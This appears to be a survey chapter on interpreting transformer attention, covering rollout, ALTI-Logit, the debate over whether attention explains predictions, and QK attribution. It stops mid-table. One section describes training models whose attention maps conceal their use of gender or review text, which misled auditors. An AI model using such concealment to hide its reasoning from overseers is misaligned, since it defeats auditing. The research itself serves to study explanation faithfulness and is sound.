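Take three tokens and two layers. In the first layer, position 2 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to tokens 1 and 2, and position 3 gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the three tokens. In the second layer, position 3 gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Step 2 turns this last row into 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. The share of token 1 at position 3 is then

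0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.24.

Rollout gives token 2 a score of 0.27 and token 3 a score of 0.50. Tokens 1 and 2 score almost the same because much of the information position 3 receives from position 2 came from token 1. In the second layer alone, the weight on token 2 is eight times the weight on token 1.

Attention flow uses the same tables but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. It calculates the largest amount that could flow between the final state and each original token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow for token 1 is

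0.05 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.50.

Tokens 2 and 3 get 0.45 and 0.55. With token 1's value included, the total is more than 1 because the method considers each token separately, as if no other token used the same connections. In this example, flow ranks token 1 above token 2, the reverse of rollout's order.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced the words one at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the top layer, these scores had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow.

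The advantage nearly disappeared on a second task, in which a small version of BERT judged whether film reviews were positive. No method's correlation with gradient-based importance scores was higher than 0.14.

### Rollout under a causal mask

Neither test used a model with a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder both methods would be biased towards the first tokens. This bias has the same cause as the pull towards early tokens, since rollout multiplies attention patterns as in that theorem. They recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

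Sinks make the problem worse. If most heads put 80% of their weight on a first token with a tiny value vector, rollout will attribute most of the final state to that token, because the method doesn't use the value vectors.

*AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on decoders and compared it with its own method, which alters attention and measures how the prediction changes. Rollout reached an average precision of 43.6 at locating the object a model had named in an image, and AtMan reached 65.5. On questions about a text, they reached 23.1 and 73.7. Rollout also gave suspiciously high scores to the last two image patches, perhaps because of the mask. These comparisons come from the paper that introduced AtMan, and rollout had to be adapted because it was designed for encoders.

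Rollout has other limitations, which also apply to encoders. It averages all heads as if they were equally important, and its fixed half-and-half mix of attention and the residual connection may not match how much attention adds to the residual stream. Its shares are never negative, so it can't show that a token made an answer less likely. It also gives the same result whether we ask why the model predicted "are" or why it didn't predict "is". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore describes rollout as tracking propagation under its own approximation, which may differ from how the model's states change.

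Rollout leaves out the MLPs as well. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which includes the MLPs by setting one token's value vector to zero and measuring how much the other tokens' states change after the whole layer. It also captures the lengths and directions of the value vectors, but each score covers only one layer.

### Attributing a logit to earlier tokens

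ALTI-Logit, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, starts from the prediction. It has four steps:

1. Choose a token, such as "are", and write its logit as a sum of terms from the embedding, the MLPs and the attention layers at the last position.
2. Split each attention term by the position it came from. For position j, multiply the weighted vector a(i, j) f(j) by the chosen token's column of the unembedding matrix, and add the results for all heads in the layer. The total may be positive or negative.
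3. Estimate how much of the state at position j came from each original token. For every layer below, ALTI estimates the positions' shares from their actual contributions, and the method multiplies these tables together as in rollout.
4. Divide each position's number among the original tokens according to these shares, and add up the results over all layers.

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the prediction of "time". Suppose that one layer reads two positions, which add 10 and 4 to the logit. If "upon" accounts for half of the first state and a quarter of the second, its contribution is

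10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6.

To explain why a model predicted one word over another, such as "has" over "have", a researcher can use the difference between their logits. The method then gives a positive number to each input word that shifted the prediction towards "has" and a negative number to each one that shifted it towards "have".

This sign matters in the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 small, name mover heads attend to the correct name and raise its logit, while other heads attend to the same name and lower it. The two kinds of head have similar attention weights, but Ferrando and colleagues could tell them apart by their effect on the logit.

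ALTI-Logit was tested on grammar tasks in which a rule identifies the words that should decide the answer, such as the subject of a verb. In GPT-2 and similar models, it ranked these words higher than methods based on gradients or on deleting words did. Accounting for how layers mix information between words helped most when the deciding word was far from the verb.

The rule identifies the words that should matter grammatically, but a model might get the right answer from a different clue. Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of sentences for this reason. In "Many people have", for example, both "Many" and "people" show that the verb should be plural.

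The method doesn't fully trace what MLPs contribute. It keeps the MLP terms at the last position separate and doesn't divide them among the original tokens, although Ferrando and colleagues found single MLP neurons with clear effects, including one that favours singular nouns such as "movie" over "movies" after "this". The mixing shares also ignore what MLPs add in earlier columns. If MLPs at "Needle" add the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the method attributes it to the words of the name, without showing that it came from the MLPs.

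The sign of an ALTI-Logit contribution is reliable only for the final step. Suppose the state at some position raises the logit by 10, but the half that came from "upon" lowers it. ALTI-Logit still gives "upon" a contribution of +5, because it splits the total in proportion to positive shares.

Finally, ALTI-Logit treats both the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains in extending the method to Llama models. In the sentence about Mary and John, the second "John" leads the name mover heads to attend to "Mary". ALTI-Logit can credit "Mary" for the information these heads copy, but it gives the second "John" no credit for its effect on their attention.

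## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

A map of attention weights seems to show which words a model used for a prediction, and many papers have presented such maps as explanations. In 2019, several research groups tested this practice and disagreed about the results, partly because they meant different things by "explanation".

### What counts as an explanation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the process behind a prediction. Its example is a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

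Asking people whether an explanation looks right tests only its plausibility. Even an explanation that helps people may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show how it made its predictions.

A prediction can also have several explanations. If a text contains two sentences about football and either is enough for the model to label it "sport", pointing to only one of them gives a true but incomplete explanation.

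*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) calls an explanation local if it covers one input and global if it covers a model's overall behaviour. An attention map for one text is at best a local explanation. The claim that a certain head copies names describes a mechanism, so it needs evidence from many texts.

### The argument against attention as explanation

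Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights faithfully explain single predictions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If the weights explain a prediction, the words with large weights are responsible for it.
2. The weights should then agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
3. Very different weights should also lead to a different prediction.
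4. In the models tested, neither happens consistently.
5. We should therefore not present the weights as an explanation of the prediction.

Most of the results come from BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, so the state at each word can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer averages these states, and the model predicts from the average. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, recognising diabetes from hospital records, answering questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

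To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the change in the prediction when they left that word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. For the BiLSTMs, the average τ across tasks and classes ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leaving words out.

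Long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise and could lower τ. The same noise affected the two other measures, but they usually agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that attention might still agree with these measures about the few most important words.

They tested the third premise in two ways. First, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the word states fixed. The prediction often changed very little, even when one word originally had a large weight. For one negative film review, the median change in the predicted score was 0.006.

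"Attention is not Explanation" searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones "was", but the score stayed at about 0.01. Such alternatives exist because the model combines many states into one weighted average. Suppose that three states would produce logits of 4, 2 and 0 if each had the full weight. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give a logit of 2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, although the two sets emphasise different words.

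Changing the weights did usually change the prediction when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words were strong evidence. Agreement with gradients was also much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler model that processed each word separately before attention. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention weights explain the BiLSTM's predictions poorly because the BiLSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer averages them.

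### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other importance measures convincing but raised two objections to the argument from alternative weights.

One can't treat attention weights as separate from the rest of the model. A trained component computes them from the text, and its parameters were trained together with those of the other components. Jain and Wallace inserted new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

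The second is that another possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. The film reviews in the data average 179 words, and the model reduces the states of those words to a single number. Many sets of weights will produce nearly the same number, but the model computed one particular set. Those weights might therefore be an explanation, though not the only one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran on BiLSTM classifiers with the same data. The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones to check whether the task needs attention. On the two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01. They dropped these tasks because shuffling weights that a model hardly needs proves little. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

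The second test trains the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights varied little for short film reviews but were already fairly arbitrary for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those patients is less surprising.

In the third test, a simple network that processes each word separately uses fixed weights taken from another model. If those weights mark useful words, the simple network should perform well. The fourth test trains a complete model to make the same predictions as the original with weights as different as possible. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the weights from this model in the simple network too, with these F1 scores:

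| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did better than the weights the simple network learned on its own, so they contain information about which words are useful. The alternative weights did much worse on three of the four tasks.

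But the fourth test also partly supports Jain and Wallace. Trained models could reproduce the original predictions with substantially different weights, although the differences were less extreme than with weights chosen separately for each text. On long reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905 with weights that hardly overlapped with the originals.

The third test shows that the weights are useful to another model, which is weaker evidence than showing that the original model relied on the highlighted words. The fourth test can't settle faithfulness either. It would count against attention if two models that make the same predictions had to work in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind such tests. But two models can reach the same predictions in different ways, so their weights could differ and still be faithful to each model.

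### Removing the items with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights identify which inputs to the attention layer matter most to the decision, whatever those inputs contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model changed its decision. The models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

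In one set of models, the final attention layer averaged states for whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. One reason may be that several sentences supported the same answer.

Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, starting with the largest attention weight, until the model's decision changed. They also tried removing items in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. If the attention weights identified the most important items, no other order should change the decision after fewer removals. But in 10 of 16 models that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts.

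Far fewer removals were enough when each state contained information only from nearby words, and fewer still when states did not mix information between words at all. Without mixing, the weights were about as good as gradients at finding important items. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for their simpler model, and suggests that much of the problem comes from processing before attention.

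### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided a weakness of the earlier tests by choosing tasks in which certain words were known to be necessary for high accuracy. They then trained models to give those words little attention. If a is the total weight on the listed words, the training loss has an added penalty of

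−λ log(1 − a),

where λ sets its strength. The penalty is 0.69λ for a weight of 0.5 and only 0.01λ for a weight of 0.01. A model can reduce it by ignoring the listed words or by finding another way to use them.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues had selected the data so that gender was a useful clue, and listed words such as "she" and "Mr". In another, a film review was followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review was on the list. They obtained these results with BERT:

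| Task | Accuracy without the listed words | Accuracy with normal training | Accuracy with the penalty | Weight on the listed words, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 13.9%, 0.01% |
| Gender | 72.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 80.8%, under 0.001% |
| Film reviews | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 59.0%, under 0.01% |

The film reviews are the clearest case. The model reached 90.9% accuracy while giving the review almost no attention weight. It must still have been using the review, because without it the model could only guess. These figures average over heads, but penalising the head with the largest weight worked about as well. Two smaller types of model lost much of their accuracy on this task, so the method doesn't always succeed.

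Pruthi and colleagues found two ways models got around the penalty. BiLSTMs moved the information into neighbouring words before attention. On the gender task, one BiLSTM was still over 99% accurate when the weights on all gender words were set to zero. A model that couldn't move information between words lengthened the listed words' vectors, which compensated for their small weights.

In a small study, three graduate students judged from biographies highlighted by attention weight whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of predictions with the normal weights and for none with the manipulated ones, although both models relied on gender. The manipulated explanations were therefore unfaithful, but the students found them nearly as trustworthy, rating them 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00 for the normal ones.

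This shows that an auditor can't use low attention weights as proof that a model ignores a word, especially if the developer may have trained the model to produce low weights. Ordinary training may not hide information in the same way.

### Bracket matching with almost any attention pattern

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attention pattern can reveal how a model solves a task. They trained transformers with a causal mask to predict the next token, as decoder-only language models do. The training texts were strings of nested brackets, such as "[()]", in which every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open.

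The obvious method keeps a list of open brackets, called a stack, and removes each bracket when it closes. Earlier researchers had found heads that attend to the last unmatched bracket, which is consistent with this method. But a model can also solve the task by giving every earlier token the same attention weight.

Take the string "[()". If the next bracket is a closing one, it must be "]". Let the value vector of "[" be s, that of "(" be p and that of ")" be −p. With equal weights, the attention output is proportional to

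s + p − p = s,

apart from a fixed contribution from a start token. The matched pair cancels out, leaving only the unmatched bracket. If several brackets are open, the vectors can also encode how deeply each is nested, so the MLP can pick the innermost one. The attention pattern would be the same for any other string of this length, but the model still matches the brackets correctly.

Wen and colleagues prove that this kind of cancellation is necessary for a class of two-layer transformers. In outline:

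1. Insert β copies of a matched pair into a string. The correct prediction for the next bracket stays the same.
2. If v is the attention output without the pairs, before normalisation, and u is the contribution of each pair, the new output is v + βu.
3. If u is not zero, the normalised output gets closer and closer to the direction of u as β grows. This direction contains no information about which bracket is still open.
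4. A model that predicts correctly for strings of any length must therefore have u = 0.

The condition restricts only the combined contribution of a matched pair. It leaves most of the attention pattern free, because changes in the values can offset changes in the weights.

The theorem assumes that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and nesting depth. It also assumes that every bracket has a nonzero value after normalisation, and that the model minimises a squared error. The proof that cancellation is also sufficient uses a large MLP after the second attention layer. A second theorem shows that matched pairs must nearly cancel in models that are only nearly optimal on strings of limited length. Allowing a more complex first layer would only add solutions.

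Ordinary training also led to many different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. On one test string, the average squared difference between two models' second-layer attention patterns was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 in one version with a restricted first layer, so the amount of variation depends on the design.

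The results show that an attention pattern alone can't identify the algorithm, even in a simple, fully understood task. A researcher could still discover the cancellation by examining the values and the MLP together with the attention weights. Wen and colleagues say that their findings don't contradict work that traces whole circuits. They also measured how well matched pairs cancelled, using attention scores together with values, and found that models with better cancellation were more accurate on strings about 16 times as long as those in training.

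### What carries over to decoder-only models

The 2019 studies mostly used classifiers with encoders, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out. Several of their results depend on features that today's language models lack.

In the BiLSTMs, all information had to pass through one attention layer just before the prediction, but in a decoder-only transformer it can take many other routes. If changing one head's weights leaves the prediction unchanged, that is therefore even weaker evidence about whether the model used a particular token.

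The argument from alternative weights may be weaker for language models. A language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, rather than the single number a binary classifier produces, so fewer sets of weights can leave its whole output unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights changed predictions considerably on the news-article question-answering task, which had many possible answers. A test that checks only the most likely next token would not benefit from the full set of probabilities.

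The mixing problem carries over to every layer after the first, but the causal mask reduces it somewhat. If a head gives position 10 a large weight, the information it reads there can come only from the first ten tokens, whereas in a BiLSTM it could come from anywhere in the text. This makes the weight easier to interpret, but it doesn't show which of those ten tokens mattered.

A developer could also train a decoder to have misleading attention weights by adding the penalty that Pruthi and colleagues used with BERT. BERT has no causal mask, but the penalty doesn't depend on the mask's absence.

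### Recent comparisons with interventions

According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), doubts about attention maps led researchers to change or remove heads and measure the effect. These interventions can also test how well attention weights indicate what matters to a prediction.

The best recent result for attention weights comes from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which introduces AT2, a method for predicting how removing parts of the input would change a language model's output. AT2 uses the attention weights of different heads as inputs to a linear model, which is fitted to the effects of actual removals to determine how much each head should count. Its predictions were competitive with those of a method that performs new removals for every text and requires much more computation. Unlike an average over heads, a fitted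 model can also distinguish heads that have similar attention weights but opposite effects, like those in the indirect-object task.

AT2 adds up separate effects, so it misses interactions between tokens, for example when either of two passages is enough for an answer. Its success also doesn't show that raw attention maps explain predictions, because AT2 needs interventions to learn which weights are informative.

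In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), raw attention weights were a poor guide to which messages changed a model's behaviour. The study inserted five kinds of message into the context of a language model that had stopped working properly. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less. Attention seemed to follow how surprising the wording was. The comparison covered only 36 cases and averaged the heads of a single layer, so particular heads might still have predicted the effect. The study also varied only the messages and did not alter the attention weights directly.

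*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer trained on a number theory problem, not a language model. Its attention weights were a roughly correct guide to which positions mattered, but were wrong in detail. They correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions were important, and were largest at positions 11 and 13. Activation patching ranked position 31, which received almost no attention, first and position 13 second. Position 11 wasn't in the top ten.

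A yes-or-no verdict on whether attention explains a prediction would miss the difference between a rough account and a detailed one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so researchers can nearly always find a case where it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. Judged this way, attention did fairly well in models that don't mix words before the attention layer, and poorly in most BiLSTMs.

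An attention pattern can also suggest the wrong function for a head. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 180 transformers with two or three layers, some of which had heads whose patterns seemed to follow the hierarchical structure of the input. The researchers made the attention weights equal and tested the models on unfamiliar data. As expected, models with one kind of hierarchical-looking head then followed the hierarchical rule less, but models with another kind followed it more. The second kind of head had therefore been weakening the behavior that its pattern suggested.

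Interventions can be unreliable too. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of removing single heads from a model with 144 heads. The corrected method set a head's output to zero before the output matrix combined it with the outputs of other heads. Its effects were almost uncorrelated with those of a common simpler method (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

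With the corrected method, the ranking of heads was nearly the same on new data, and removing the top five had a much larger effect than removing comparable heads. But there was only weak evidence that the top five were specific to the task. A mismatch between attention weights and the effects of removing heads may therefore come from the removal method, so researchers should check that method against controls before attributing the mismatch to the weights.

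## Explaining why a head attends where it does

An attention weight shows where a head read from, but not why. The reason is in the QK circuit, which compares the states at two positions to produce the score behind the weight. Each state can hold thousands of numbers, so an explanation people can follow has to name the properties of the text that made the two states match.

### What attribution graphs leave out

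Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how a model gets from a prompt to its next token, and Lindsey and colleagues used them for the Dallas and rhyming examples. Each node in the graph is a feature that is active at some position, and each link shows how much one feature raises or lowers another in a later layer. The features come from transcoders, which replace the model's MLPs and approximate their outputs with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

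The researchers calculate the links by running the model once and then holding its attention patterns fixed. Information then moves between positions in known proportions, so one feature's effect on another is linear and simple to calculate. But the graph can't show where those proportions came from. It also adds up the contributions of all heads, so it doesn't show which heads carried a link.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong link from "Sally" features at the word "Sally" to the prediction at the last word. This link shows that the model copied the earlier "Sally", but because the graph holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model attended to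 that word instead of "visiting" or "sad". Kamath and colleagues say this gap makes the graphs useless for many prompts, because the main step is choosing where to attend. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, also hold attention fixed in their graphs of image-generating transformers.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Without position encodings, the score from position i to position j is x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the states x_i and x_j separately. If each state is a sum of parts, the score is a sum with one term for every pair of parts.

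Kamath and colleagues get the parts from sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few active features, plus a constant bias and an error for whatever the features miss. Each feature is a fixed direction multiplied by an activation, which says how strongly the feature is present. Suppose that the state at i has features u₁ and u₂ with activations a₁ and a₂, and the state at j has features v₁ and v₂ with activations c₁ and c₂. If G(u, v) stands for u W_Q W_Kᵀ vᵀ / √d, and we leave out the bias and error, then

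score = a₁c₁ G(u₁, v₁) + a₁c₂ G(u₁, v₂) + a₂c₁ G(u₂, v₁) + a₂c₂ G(u₂, v₂).

Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates G from the activations in each term. G depends only on the model's weights, so researchers can calculate it without any text, while the activations depend on the input.

In a version of the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to continue the second "Mary" with "Sue". Suppose that the query position has a "Mary" feature with activation 2 and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature with activation 1. The key position, "Sue", has a "token after 'Mary'" feature with activation 3 and the same "name of an aunt or uncle" feature with activation 2. With made-up values of G, the score could be

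2 × 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 × 1 = 3 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 5.

Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku. The first and last pairs contributed and the two mixed pairs contributed little, so two independent reasons for attending to "Sue" added up.

Including the bias and the error, the query and the key each have four parts, which gives 16 terms. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) groups these terms by separating each state's average from what is specific to the input. Two of the four groups use only the average key, so they add the same amount to the score of every position the head could read. The softmax ignores such a constant, so a term in these groups can be large without affecting where the head attends. Terms that combine the average query with a specific key do affect it, because they give the head a standing preference. In the "Mary Sue" example, the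 query-side bias interacted with features for names in general, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current word is.

Real states have many more than two active features, and 100 on each side would make 10,000 pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that a score may depend on a balance of many positive and negative terms, which a short rule can't express. More encouragingly, most of the pairs examined in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* hardly interacted.

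### Which heads carried a link

A large model has thousands of heads, and most of them don't matter for a given link. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings, which say how much each head contributed to a link between two features. For a source feature with direction v_s and activation a_s, and a target feature with direction v_t and activation a_t,

loading of a head = a_s × a_t × (attention weight) × (v_s W_V W_O v_tᵀ).

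The last factor measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. Suppose the activations are 2 and 1. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a last factor of 0.2 has a loading of 0.36, while a head with an attention weight of 0.3 and a last factor of 1 has a loading of 0.6. The second head contributes more to the link even though its attention weight is only a third as large.

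The formula works only if information passes through a single attention layer between the two features. In a graph built from transcoders, the features may be many layers apart, and the number of possible sequences of heads grows exponentially with that distance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and calculating links only between neighbouring layers. However, links that pass through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

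### Induction in the "Aunt Sally" prompt

The head loadings showed that a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the last position. According to the QK attributions, these heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. The second search can succeed only if the state at "Sally" already records that "Aunt" came before it. Recording the preceding word is the first step of the induction mechanism.

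A different set of heads had moved that information. At "Sally", query features for first names matched key features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". If a text mentions several people with titles, each name should attend to its own title, which presumably also requires information about position. Kamath and colleagues left this open.

To test the account, the researchers changed the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" for the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They made this change only in the input to those heads' QK circuits, so the content the heads could copy stayed the same. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This result is good evidence for the account because the intervention changed only the information the heads use to decide where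 to attend.

Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to change so many heads because of self-repair, in which heads in later layers start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Self-repair thus explains part of the original number, but the task still involved several heads.

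The matching can also be much looser than in a textbook induction head. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for browsing what heads do across many texts, to find a Haiku head that matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". The query feature represents the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represents a line break after that sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, just as an ordinary induction head copies a word.

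### Opposites, multiple choice and yes-or-no questions

Haiku completes the French prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand" ("big"). The original attribution graph linked "small" features to "large" features. The researchers suspected that certain heads reverse meanings, but they couldn't confirm this or explain what made the heads act on this prompt.

Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads formed the link, with "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When they suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to predict "grand" and began to predict "petit" or French synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

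In the multiple-choice case, the question is when World War II ended, and the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The old graph again showed only that the model copied "B" from "B". With QK attribution, Kamath and colleagues found "correct answer" features on the key side. These interacted with the query-side bias and with a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads are therefore always biased towards attending to correct answers, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

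The researchers then weakened the "correct answer" features at option B and strengthened them at A or C. The model's answer changed, and they take this as confirmation of the mechanism. Their account doesn't fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war contributed, but the errors of the sparse autoencoders hid the rest.

In another case, the model's answer depended on where some heads attended. When Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and others do so if they clash. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second, while "red" and "banana" have the reverse effect. Kamath and colleagues weakened one "yellow" feature and strengthened one "red" feature in the queries of these heads, and the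 answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first worked out the right colour or sum and then compared it with the one in the prompt.

### From one prompt to a head's general behaviour

Luger and colleagues re-examined the multiple-choice head on a broad range of text. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped label the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, key features marked some content as relevant, and query features indicated that the model was about to repeat it. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples and aren't fully convinced.

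Attributions for single examples can also miss a limit on what a head does. Haiku's tokeniser splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. The attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the other digits, which suggests that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested all of these years, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

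QK attribution is most useful when the words themselves don't explain the attention. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The pair of features that contributed most to the attention score was "Ivory Coast" on the query side and "Zambian" on the key side. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity.

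The later head seems to attend more strongly between things that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They also wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. A map of attention weights would have shown only a link between "Ivory" and "a".

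### What the sum of pairs doesn't explain

QK attribution explains a head's attention score for one position, but the attention weight on that position also depends on the scores of all other positions. Explaining why a head attended to one word may therefore require explaining why it didn't attend to another. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the feature pairs for every position, including pairs that lower a score, but they must search by hand for the ones that matter.

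Luger and colleagues suggest that heads might use this competition to prioritize what they attend to. A head could attend to A if A is present and otherwise to B, by giving A higher scores. The researchers had studied only one pair of positions at a time, so they would have missed any such rule.

Position encodings also complicate the sum. In RoPE, rotating the queries and keys makes each G depend on the distance between positions, so the same two features can attract attention at one distance but not another. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without such encodings, but say it can extend to all the common designs they know of.

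### Searching for features chosen in advance

One can avoid the errors of a feature dictionary by deciding beforehand what to look for. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this in three steps:

1. Collect queries together with keys that match them in one property, such as category, and keys that don't, while keeping other properties the same.
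2. Multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, and average the resulting tables separately for matching and non-matching pairs.
3. Subtract the second table from the first. The main directions in the difference show where the queries and keys represent the property.

Some heads in Llama 3.1 8B pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, occupied a single direction. When researchers swapped the components along these directions between the keys of two items, much of the attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping components along random directions had far less effect. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use other information.

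Researchers found two kinds of information in heads that answer questions such as which box the jam is in. One was the item's place in the order, which took up two or three dimensions, and the other was the identity of the word, which took up nine or ten. Changing either shifted some of the attention, and changing both shifted most of it. The method divides each attention score into a part for order, a part for the word and a remainder. The remainder usefully shows how much is still unexplained, but researchers have to guess which properties might account for it.

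### Training attention to be sparse

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model to make it easier to explain. They gave each pair of positions in each head a gate that is either open or closed:

weights = gate × softmax(scores).

The query and key determine the probability that the gate is open. Further training then reduces the expected number of open gates, as long as the model's loss stays below a chosen target. They applied this to GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and to OLMo-7B:

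| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
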